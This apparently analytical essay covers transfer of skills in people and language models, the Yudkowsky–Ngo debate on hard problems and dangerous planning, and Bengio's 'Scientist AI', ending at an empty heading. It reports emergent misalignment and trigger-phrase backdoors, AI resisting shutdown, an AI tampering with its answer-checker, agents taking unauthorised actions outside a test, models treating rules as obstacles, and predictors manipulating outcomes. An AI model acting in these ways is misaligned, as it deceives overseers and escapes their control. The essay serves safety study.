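Psychologists now call improvement on similar tasks near transfer and improvement on very different ones far transfer. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have combined the results of many experiments on both. They measure effects in standard deviations:

| Training, in children | Tested on | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (2017) | Similar memory tasks | 0.46 |
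| Working memory (2017) | Other abilities, such as reasoning and arithmetic | 0.12 |
| Chess (2016) | School subjects and mental abilities | 0.34 |
| Music (2020) | School subjects and mental abilities | 0.18 |

An effect of 0.46 would move an average child ahead of about 68% of untrained children, and an effect of 0.12 ahead of about 55%. Even the smaller figures are probably too high. Children who start something new may try harder on the tests, so a fair experiment gives the comparison group a new activity as well. The effect was close to zero in the music studies that did this, and few of the chess studies did it. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training and found no far transfer once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results.

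Training doesn't seem to transfer any better in adults. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people use brain-training games for six weeks. They improved at the games but not at other tests, including some that used closely related abilities.

How can this be true if all mental tests correlate? In the earlier example, tests A and B had loadings on g of 0.8 and 0.7 and a correlation of 0.56. Suppose practice raises a person's score on A by one standard deviation.

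- If practice worked by raising a single common cause, B would rise by 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.88 standard deviations.
- If practice improved a random selection of the processes that A uses, as Thomson's theory allows, B would rise by 0.56.
- If practice improved only what is peculiar to A, B wouldn't rise at all.

The correlation of 0.56 among people who haven't practised fits all three possibilities. Experiments suggest that human practice is usually close to the third. In a case from 1980, a student known as SF trained himself to repeat back 79 digits, up from about seven, mostly by grouping them into running times, which he knew well. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember about six.

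Years of schooling have broader effects than brain training. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But a school teaches many things, so pupils could gain on many tests without skill in one subject carrying over to unrelated ones. In an earlier study of older Scottish people, Ritchie and two other colleagues found that education's benefits were better described as improvements in particular skills than as an improvement in general intelligence (g).

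We can't infer from any of this how far skills will transfer in a neural network. Evolution and years of experience have shaped a child's brain before her first chess lesson, and an hour of chess a week changes it very little. Training a language model on one subject can change the parameters the model uses for everything else.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

There are two common ways to train a language model further. In imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, the model gets worked solutions, often from a stronger model, and training makes each next word of those solutions more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

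Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods using Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters. Both methods used the same mathematics problems and nothing else. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
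| Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model's programming, while imitation made it worse. Imitation also halved the model's score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. When the team examined more than 20 models that other people had trained, gains again carried over to other tasks more reliably in those trained with reinforcement learning.

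The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing a model's average proportional gain on other tests by its average proportional gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio was about 80% on the other reasoning tests, but most of that came from a planning test on which the score started very low and rose sixfold. Without the planning test, the ratio is about 15%.

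A jump like the one in planning may come from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning. The original model had learned to continue text rather than answer questions, and such models often reach the right answer but fail to present it in the form a test requires. Training on any examples that end with a clearly marked answer could fix this.

Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it builds on things the model already sometimes does, while imitation trains it to copy another model's habits. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words less than imitation did. It often affected logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

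They also measured how far the model's internal activity had shifted, and these results make the explanation less convincing. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation (38.2), yet the scores were 53.2 and 21.1. A second model that imitated shorter solutions shifted by 113.7 and scored 29.0. If large shifts caused forgetting, this model should have scored lowest.

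In other experiments, reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation, but the benefits were modest. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that models trained only on mathematics kept their other skills better with reinforcement learning, though their gains outside mathematics were limited. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model scored 83% before training, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning. Arithmetic is close to the training material, so this is near transfer. The model already formatted its answers correctly on this test, which makes it more likely that the five-point gain came from better reasoning.

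### Some fields need their own training

Mathematics may be an unusual place to start. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields. For each field, they used 3,000 problems to train separate copies of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They then tested every copy in all six fields.

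Both models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training in other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program will output without running it) only after training on problems of the same kind. Learning to write programs therefore did little to help them predict what programs do, although a human programmer would find it hard to learn one without the other. The patterns were very similar in the two models, even though one was four times the size of the other, so the larger size didn't make training in other fields more useful for these three skills.

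Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' original training. It included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training of almost any kind could bring that knowledge out. It included far fewer logic puzzles, so the models had to learn those skills from scratch. The researchers inferred how familiar each field was rather than varying it in an experiment, but other results point the same way. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each of four fields separately. Training on any one of them raised the model's score on a mathematics test by about 20 percentage points. Scores on logic and on puzzles again improved mainly with training in the same field.

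If training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics about as much as training on mathematics does, the model probably isn't learning any mathematics from the puzzles. A student back from a long holiday may do better in physics after a week of history homework, because she is back in the habit of working carefully. Cheng and colleagues cite even stranger cases, in which models improved after training with wrong or random labels, or on a single example.

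This weakens the case for a single mechanism. Skill does transfer between fields, but much of what transfers seems to be general habits, such as checking a step before moving on, that let a model use knowledge it already had. When a model lacked a specific skill, training in another field rarely supplied it, and Hanson could fairly cite this as support for his view. Yudkowsky could reply that those general habits add 20 points to mathematics scores, and that the original training, which taught the model all its fields at once, may have built shared mechanisms that later experiments can't detect.

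The results also vary with the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems improved Qwen3's coding but not all its other skills. So reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too, and the results from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model don't establish a general rule.

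Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to pick the best of several proposed answers. Practice on mathematics made them better at choosing between programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. This may be because feedback on programs is less reliable, since a faulty program can pass a short series of tests, while a wrong numerical answer is easy to detect.

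*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a different asymmetry between problems with checkable answers and open-ended requests. One group of models practised on ordinary chat requests, with answers scored by a reward model, a second AI that estimates how good an answer is. These models became almost as good at mathematics as models that had practised mathematics. But models that learned only from an answer-checker soon stopped improving at open-ended tasks.

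These experiments used models that are small by commercial standards and trained them only briefly. *GlyphBench* (2026) cautions that a rise in one field's score isn't comparable with a rise in another's, because the problems and the room for improvement differ. It trained models on games, mathematics or code and then tested them all on the same separate set of reasoning problems, which more experiments should do.

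### Specialists against generalists

A developer can build AI skill in several fields without relying on transfer, by training a separate system for each. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one fairly general learning method to reach superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

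AlphaFold 2 shows that a program can also solve much of a hard scientific problem without having unrelated skills such as conversation. It predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. In a 2020 contest, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

Both systems had advantages that are missing in many fields. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already determined. No comparable collection of correct answers exists for running a company or deciding which experiment to do next.

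Mathematics lies somewhere in between, and specialists and generalists have competed directly in it. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Some solutions took up to three days, while pupils get two sessions of four and a half hours.

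A year later, Google DeepMind used a version of its general model, Gemini, and OpenAI used an experimental general model. Within the students' time limit, each model solved five problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

Breadth wasn't necessary for this standard of mathematics, because specialists reached it after another year's progress. Harmonic, a company that builds specialised mathematical AI, reported that its system, Aristotle, had also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean. Google also gave its model extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints about how to approach Olympiad problems, so breadth may not fully explain that model's result.

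Breadth was convenient. A general model can read a problem as the examiners wrote it, and it has already learned from all the mathematics in its training text. Even AlphaProof benefited from a general model, Gemini, which DeepMind used to translate about a million ordinary problems into formal ones for AlphaProof to practise on. The general and specialised approaches have since moved closer together. For example, the 2026 work on counterexamples trained a language model with symbolic verifiers, which check its answers exactly, much as Lean does for a specialised prover.

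*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that a thousand separate narrow networks would beat one general system on any real business or military objective, given the same data and computation. It offers no experiment, and the Olympiad results can't test the prediction because nobody outside the companies knows how much computation each system used. A fair test would give two teams the same budget and the same list of jobs. The result would depend heavily on the list, since narrow networks should do well on jobs defined in advance and badly on unexpected ones.

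Advocates of building only narrow systems can therefore cite AlphaFold and Aristotle as proof that the approach sometimes works. But narrow systems also have to compete with the convenience of a product that does everything. None of these results shows whether a system that can prove the hardest theorems must also be good at planning.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Tendencies, like skills, can transfer between fields, and they sometimes spread much further. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions,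 it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

In another version of the experiment, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. That model's other answers remained normal, so poor programming alone didn't cause the effect. The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant, and a model that learned to deceive its users about code became more inclined to do harm elsewhere.

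The effect was weaker on a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, where the rate was about 6%, and the rate was lower in some other models. But data other than code can also cause the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and found it even in a model with half a billion parameters.

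A plausible explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and the new examples make it more likely to imitate an unpleasant kind. OpenAI researchers found evidence for this in 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to a toxic character, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. As with the puzzles that improved its mathematics, a little training seems to have brought out something the model had already learned.

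Developers who give a model narrow training therefore need to test it well beyond the task they trained it on, and even broad tests can miss the problem. In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues used training examples that contained flawed code only when the user's request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but only when the phrase appeared.

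## Does solving hard problems require dangerous planning?

Training on flawed code changed a model's tendencies, but Yudkowsky worries more about the abilities a model would gain from training on hard science. He thinks an AI that can solve very hard scientific problems will probably also be able to plan against people, even if nobody teaches it to, because both require the same skill of finding a way to reach a goal.

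He defended this view in September 2021 in a long written debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, with Nate Soares as moderator. Ngo and Yudkowsky never set the argument out in steps, and Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main idea. His remarks add up to something like this:

1. Solving a really hard problem means searching a huge number of possible actions for the few that lead to the result you want.
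2. Training a system on such problems tends to produce methods of search that work in many fields, because a few shared methods are easier to find than a separate solution to every subproblem.
3. Those methods work on people, money and computers as well as on molecules and equations.
4. So an AI that is good enough at hard science will be close to being able to outwit people, unless somebody takes special care to prevent it.

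Yudkowsky adds "by default" to nearly every step of his argument. He said his picture of intelligence rules out very little, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. So he accepts that the ability to solve hard problems can in principle be separated from dangerous planning, but he doubts that anyone will manage it with known training methods before somebody builds a dangerous system.

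The argument concludes only that an AI could outwit people. It might never do so, so the argument needs a further step to show that disaster would follow.

### Searching for a plan

The searches in the first premise work in roughly the same way. The system considers possible actions, predicts and scores the result of each, and keeps the action with the best score. A chess program does this with moves, and a chemist does something similar with molecules.

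Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the strength of the search, whatever is doing the searching. He asks people to imagine a faulty time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, its output will kill them. Soares makes the same point about a business plan that makes its owner rich almost every time anyone tries it, whatever competitors do. He argues that such a plan must include good ways of finding rivals' weak points and putting pressure on them, and that those instructions are dangerous no matter who wrote them.

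The steps of a successful plan also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, then two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. As training removes this kind of waste, a system's actions work more consistently towards the same result. Mathematicians have proved that choices without such waste fit a single consistent set of preferences. But the theorems don't restrict what those preferences are, so a system could be very effective at pursuing something its developers never wanted.

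Soares also explains why such a system might resist its operators. A plan that reaches a distant goal despite surprises must correct for whatever disrupts it, including the system being switched off. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create, which Soares considers a very unnatural thing to ask for.

Ngo replied that planning is different from pursuing goals. He imagined a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation, then writes a plan without trying to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but argued that if a user described the real world to the system and carried out its plan, the system would be as dangerous as any other planner, even though nothing inside it had changed.

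Ngo then suggested training a planner to spend 99% of its thinking on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that spends 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators is lethal.

These are good reasons to fear any plan that reliably succeeds in the open world against opposition, but much weaker reasons to fear a search through possible proofs, because a proof that a computer checks doesn't have to overcome anyone's opposition.

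### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of the second and third premises is about driving. A good driver copes with bends, rain and other motorists that nobody could have listed beforehand. These problems are the same in a red car as in a blue one, so a system that has only driven red cars can also drive blue ones. A developer could train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but could hardly make it excellent in red cars and incompetent in blue ones.

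Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that an AI scientist would be only a small step from being able to manipulate people, even if it never needed to do so for its science.

The comparison explains Yudkowsky's claim but isn't evidence for it. Red and blue cars obviously pose the same problems, but it isn't obvious that chemistry and deceit do. He chose an extreme case on purpose, and he also describes the opposite mistake of believing that a program can't play tic-tac-toe without an algorithm that can do anything a human can. Some people seriously made similar predictions about Go, and AlphaGo refuted them.

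Chemistry and deceit lie somewhere between these extremes, and Yudkowsky thinks most people underestimate how much the two overlap. In his view, they don't know what mental work goes into proving a theorem, so they overlook how much of it also goes into making a stone axe or managing a rival. Someone who knew more would see more overlap, so he concludes that people should expect more than they can now see.

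Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the brain areas that serve them, would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Since ignorance can bias people in either direction, we can't tell from ignorance alone whether to expect more overlap between abilities or less.

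### Ngo's case for a wide safe range

Ngo's clearest example was an AI that only proves theorems. Developers might train it alongside a second AI that keeps giving it harder theorems to prove. He expected it could become far better than any human mathematician without goals about the world outside mathematics.

Ngo had a similar hope for models trained mainly to make predictions. Such a model might understand the world much better than people do but lack most of people's machinery for pursuing goals, because it would have had little use for that machinery. GPT-3 could already do various reasoning tasks while showing little sign of goals. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if models had needed training in complicated environments, where they had to act, before they could reason.

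Humans combine intelligence with a desire for power, but Ngo thinks much of this comes from their history. Their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and compete for position within a group. Parents also can't pass on their knowledge through their genes, so each generation has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours flexible learners. A network that learns mathematics from examples hasn't been shaped by these pressures. Human brains evolved to deal with other people and hardly at all to do science, so Ngo expected it to be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of talent for science than one with that level of talent for conquest.

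He also argued that the ability to act on the world comes in degrees. An AI trained to run experiments that last a few hours or days might be very good at them but lose track of what it was doing if left to work for a month, because its training never rewarded it for remembering that long.

Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would stay where the developers set it. He recalled the language model Transformer-XL, which was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and said a hundredfold one would surprise him only a little.

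Even if the most powerful AIs must pursue goals, there may be a wide range of less powerful AIs that are better than people at research but poor at seizing power. People could also supply what these AIs lack. Ngo hoped to use such AIs to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

### How far Yudkowsky agreed

Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He thought developers might build a shallow system that proves the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It would memorise a vast number of patterns from practising against itself and search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view didn't rule it out.

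He also agreed that a theorem prover would be much easier to build without goals than most other powerful systems. It would need an outer program to direct the search, but that program might not have to reflect on itself. He thought an AI no smarter than a person of fairly low intelligence, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world.

His worry grows with the amount of the real world that a task involves:

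| Task | What the system has to search through | Yudkowsky's view in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that a computer can check | Possible proofs | A shallow system might manage it |
| Explaining data that other people collected | Possible causes of the data | More dangerous than mathematics, perhaps less so than active science |
| Choosing experiments | Actions and their likely results | Needs real planning |
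| Designing molecular machines that work outdoors | Long chains of action in the open world | Possible without skill at manipulating people, "but not by default" |

Yudkowsky says science differs from proving theorems in three ways: people have to understand and judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it usually has to plan experiments. Ngo replied that modelling the real world and affecting it are both matters of degree. Some physics problems are barely distinguishable from mathematics, and a file of measurements from a particle collider is very different from the experience of living in a body.

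They also disagreed about how much an AI needs to achieve. Yudkowsky wanted the first powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and he couldn't think of anything a weak or narrow system could do that would be enough. He agreed that a safe AI is easy to build if it doesn't have to do much. His argument is about politics as much as intelligence. A company that only wants new antibiotics doesn't need its AI to stop other developers, so it could stay within Ngo's safe range even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else, though its competitors might not.

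### What it would take to cure cancer

Ngo's hopes depend on the tasks being fairly small. Gillen and Barnett argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) that an AI able to do the largest tasks, such as curing cancer or repeating the Manhattan Project, would have to direct its behaviour towards outcomes and keep learning as it worked.

They distinguish two ways of telling a system what to do. You can describe an outcome, or you can put constraints on how the system behaves. For a pure outcome goal:

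P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

Once you know how the world turned out, learning what the system did won't help you judge whether it succeeded. If the tumour is gone and the patient is otherwise unharmed, it doesn't matter which treatment did it. For a constraint, the reverse is true. If you know everything the system said today, learning how the world looks next year won't help you judge whether it kept to a rule against lying.

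Nobody knows the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, so people can only specify the outcome. Gillen and Barnett think the system must work out its own responses to obstacles, because nobody could store them all beforehand. A project with ten stages and one of ten possible obstacles at each can go wrong in ten billion different ways. A hundred stored responses would be enough if the right response to each obstacle never depended on the other obstacles, but in research it usually depends on what has happened so far, and some obstacles are new to everyone.

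Simple constraints won't reliably hold back a system that searches this well. A rule against false statements, for example, still lets it mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. Gillen and Barnett claim only that the AI has to be good enough at reaching outcomes to finish the task. They don't rule out constraints that work, and they don't think the AI must pursue its goal by any means necessary.

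The AI would also have to learn things that its first training didn't cover. For example, scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers to estimate quantities too hard to calculate exactly. Nobody could have taught them these methods beforehand. People could decide what the AI learns next, but they would have to understand the research well enough to know what was missing, which would slow the research down. If they agreed to whatever the AI asked to learn, the AI would be directing its own learning.

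An AI that behaves safely after training can also stop doing so as it keeps learning. Gillen and Barnett imagine an AI that trains on hard puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the program that checks its answers. Training penalises cheating, and the AI stops. Its developers hope it has learned something like a moral rule against cheating, but it may only have picked up a false belief that cheating doesn't work. Once it learns that cheating can work, it may start cheating again.

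One objection is that a single AI doesn't have to do everything a project needs. A scientific assistant could propose theories, check proofs and analyse results, while people choose the aim, run the experiments and decide what to try next. One of Gillen and Barnett's own examples fits this objection fairly well. Bernhard Riemann made integration rigorous in the nineteenth century using other mathematicians' work on limits, and he needed no laboratory. An assistant doing similar work would still search, but only through ideas, and it wouldn't need the goal of getting a treatment to patients.

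Gillen and Barnett's remarks about speed are a partial answer. People would become the bottleneck, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to let the assistant make more of the decisions. If people carried out its suggestions without understanding them, they and the assistant would together be the kind of planner Soares described. So Gillen and Barnett's argument is a reason not to hand a whole project to an AI, but it doesn't rule out using one for the theoretical parts, which would be safer but slower.

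### Is it all or nothing?

Gillen and Barnett treat goal pursuit as a matter of degree. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, takes the much stronger view that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that any mind that has it contains the machinery for scheming.

He compares it to Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A machine either meets this standard or doesn't. Ruthenis believes human thought has a similar property. He thinks people can represent any mathematical object, and can also group many things and treat them as one new thing. For example, they can think of many traders as a market, or a series of chess moves as a strategy. The market or strategy follows new rules, which people can also learn.

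On this view, general intelligence for mathematics alone makes no sense. Anyone who invents a new field of mathematics has to master ideas unlike any they have met before. An AI that could do that could also master ideas about people, and Ruthenis thinks an AI that couldn't would be of little use to science.

One reply from his critics is that even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, is an example. If general intelligence is similar, AI systems may have crossed the threshold decades ago without anyone noticing, and crossing it can't be what makes a system dangerous.

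Another critic accepts that the ability to handle any idea may be all or nothing but denies that gaining it would make an AI suddenly more powerful. The qualities that produce this ability, such as how complicated and general a system's habits of thought are, could grow smoothly past the threshold. AI already helps researchers build better AI, so another feedback loop may not change much.

A third suggestion, from a reader who has some sympathy with Ruthenis, shows how a sharp threshold could still give plenty of warning. Suppose each idea a system has leads on average to *r* more ideas. The total number that grow out of one idea, counting the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*):

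| *r* | Total ideas |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | No limit |

Something does change completely at 1, but by then the system is already five times as productive, and anyone measuring it would have noticed.

Ruthenis replies that tests might miss the change. General reasoning could start out weak inside a system that mostly runs on older habits, and outsiders couldn't tell such a system from a very good imitator. He would also discount many AI discoveries as combinations of known ideas, and he expects an AI that does something too original to discount to be dangerous already. His claim could still be true, but developers could find very little evidence against it even if it were false.

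### The premises against the record

Some of the evidence since 2021 supports the first premise. Reasoning models do much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer at once, so searching for a solution helps. But AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes without planning how to affect the world, and the systems that reached gold-medal scores on Olympiad problems searched for proofs. Hard problems often need search, but that search is not always through actions that affect people.

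The second premise has the weakest support. If training on one kind of problem produced methods that work on every kind, skill should have spread further in the transfer experiments. Training on mathematics or code did improve some other subjects, but models mostly needed to practice logic puzzles to get better at them. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was talking about bigger models and much harder training.

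The third premise has better evidence, at least for systems that can use a computer. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude Mythos Preview became good at attacking computer systems because it became good at programming, which is about as close to the example of the red and blue cars as anything yet observed. In *PropensityBench*, many models treated a rule as another obstacle, but some leading models did this much less often than others. A capable planner may be able to get round a rule and still usually follow it, and whether it does seems to depend a good deal on its training.

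In August 2026 METR reported that AI agents working on a bounded test had taken serious, unauthorised actions outside it, apparently to find out how the test was scored. This supports the third premise, because the agents applied their problem-solving to the people and systems around the task as well as the task itself. It also shows that giving an AI a limited task doesn't guarantee that it will act only within that task.

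It leaves the second premise open. Developers had built those agents to act on computers, and the test was about cyber security, so the agents didn't pick up the relevant skills by accident while learning something harmless. It also doesn't show that they had lasting aims of their own, since the aim of doing well on the test is enough to explain what they did. Nobody has yet reported similar behaviour from a system that can only prove theorems, but such a system couldn't take those actions anyway, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about what it had learned.

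### How the 2021 expectations turned out

Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that making language models bigger, which he called "Stack More Layers", would not by itself lead to a GPT-6 that was truly a general AI. There is now a model called GPT-6, and people disagree about whether it is truly a general AI. Besides making models bigger than GPT-3, developers added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. So he was right to expect that something would have to be added, although a prediction about scale alone is hard to refute.

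He was more clearly right about one detail. He noted that people could make DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero search more deeply but couldn't do the same with GPT-3, and he expected dangerous systems to allow this kind of adjustment. Reasoning models do, because users can let them think for longer.

But he also expected the first general AI to look quite different from the GPT series. Today's leading models are recognisable descendants of GPT-3, and they can do much more than a store of shallow patterns should allow. During the debate, he and Ngo agreed that one could test for shallowness by giving a system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it failed. Leading models failed almost completely at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September. Hidden practice may explain part of that rise, but the result is still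 evidence against the view that language models only memorise.

Soares expected a sudden change once AI systems could make coherent long-term plans. No such change is obvious so far. The best general scores stayed close to their trend in 2026, although cyber skill rose above its trend. Soares never gave a date for the change, so he can still say it lies ahead.

Ngo predicted the order of events well. Models learned to reason from text before developers trained them to act in complicated environments, the order he found reassuring. Their abilities also became very uneven, as he expected. GPT-5, for example, knew a great deal but couldn't store new long-term memories, which most human plans depend on. He also foresaw that developers would produce large amounts of data rewarding models for following instructions.

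Ngo's example of an AI that loses track of long tasks has held up less well. He was right that the ability to keep going comes in degrees and depends on training. But on METR's figures, the length of the software tasks AI can complete has lately been growing roughly sevenfold a year. Companies had good reason to train this ability, because customers will pay for an AI that can finish a long job unsupervised. AI systems have been moving quickly through the range Ngo described because hardly anyone able to build them has wanted to stop partway.

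## Can an AI understand the world without pursuing goals?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate how probable things are, without trying to change anything. People would decide what to do with its answers.

In their view, an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent:

- Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.
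- Goal-directedness is preferring some outcomes to others.
- Affordances are the means to act, such as a bank account, a robot arm or access to the internet.

Agency is like the product of the three, because it is zero if any of them is zero. A brilliant person with locked-in syndrome may have plans but is too paralysed to carry them out. EVR, the accountant with frontal lobe damage, kept his knowledge and could move freely but could hardly pursue a goal.

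Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible but have no goals, and it could act only by giving a probability. Bengio and colleagues restrict two of the three ingredients, goals and means of acting, because each comes in degrees and one restriction might partly fail. The second restriction is weaker than it sounds, though, because people who trust the AI's answers will act on them.

### One question from start to finish

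Suppose the fish in a lake died last summer. The weather was unusually hot, and local farmers had just started using a new fertiliser. An official asks whether the fish would die again if the farmers used the fertiliser in a cool summer. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The system first sorts its evidence, recording the count of dead fish as an observation. It records a newspaper article blaming the fertiliser as "a newspaper claimed that the fertiliser killed the fish", which is true even if the newspaper was wrong. The system must work out separately whether the fertiliser killed them. An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write, which isn't always true.

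Next, a world model generates theories of cause and effect. It weights each theory by multiplying how plausible the theory was before the evidence by how probable the theory makes that evidence. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, much as in Legg and Hutter's formula, so simpler theories start out more plausible.

| Theory | Starting weight | Probability of last summer's deaths | Product | Share of total |
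|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fertiliser kills fish | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 57% |
| Heat kills the fish | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 29% |
| The fertiliser kills fish, but only in hot weather | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 14% |

Finally, an inference machine answers the question by averaging over the theories. If the first theory gives an 80% chance of deaths in a cool summer and the others give 10%, the answer is 0.57 × 80% + 0.29 × 10% + 0.14 × 10%, or about 50%. A system that used only the leading theory would answer 80%. Averaging is also safer when the leading theory predicts no harm, because a less likely theory that does predict harm still affects the answer.

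A real system couldn't list every theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is easy to say whether rain makes grass wet, but much harder to tell from wet grass whether it rained, because sprinklers, snow and many other things could also have wet it. Thirty possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways. The researchers would therefore train a neural network to approximate the average, using practice questions that the world model generates.

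Each question has one correct answer, given the data and the starting weights, so they expect more computation to make the system both more accurate and safer. This expectation concerns the end result of training, and the answers from a system with limited computation could be some way from the correct ones. When they wrote the proposal, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised problems, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

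### Could goals creep back in?

A system that understands people must be able to model their goals, including bad ones. This is a problem for language models, because a model that accurately predicts a con artist's next email has also written that email. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that the con artist is lying. A historian can explain a dictator's strategy without sharing his ambitions, so it makes sense to distinguish modeling a goal from pursuing it.

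A predictor might also learn to make its own predictions come true. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to exploit this effect. Bengio and colleagues would train their predictor on a fixed collection of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. It would also keep no memory between questions.

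One proposal is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which removes any benefit from manipulating readers. But this makes some answers less useful. For example, a bank might have a 5% chance of failing if the forecast stays secret and a very different chance once it is public.

Another worry is that the world model might settle on a theory that fits the data but contains a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would make the theory longer, and ten extra bits would cut the theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions.

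This reply is only partly convincing, because any good theory of human behaviour already has to describe how people pursue goals. A hidden agenda could reuse that description and might need few extra bits. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

### What LawZero has added

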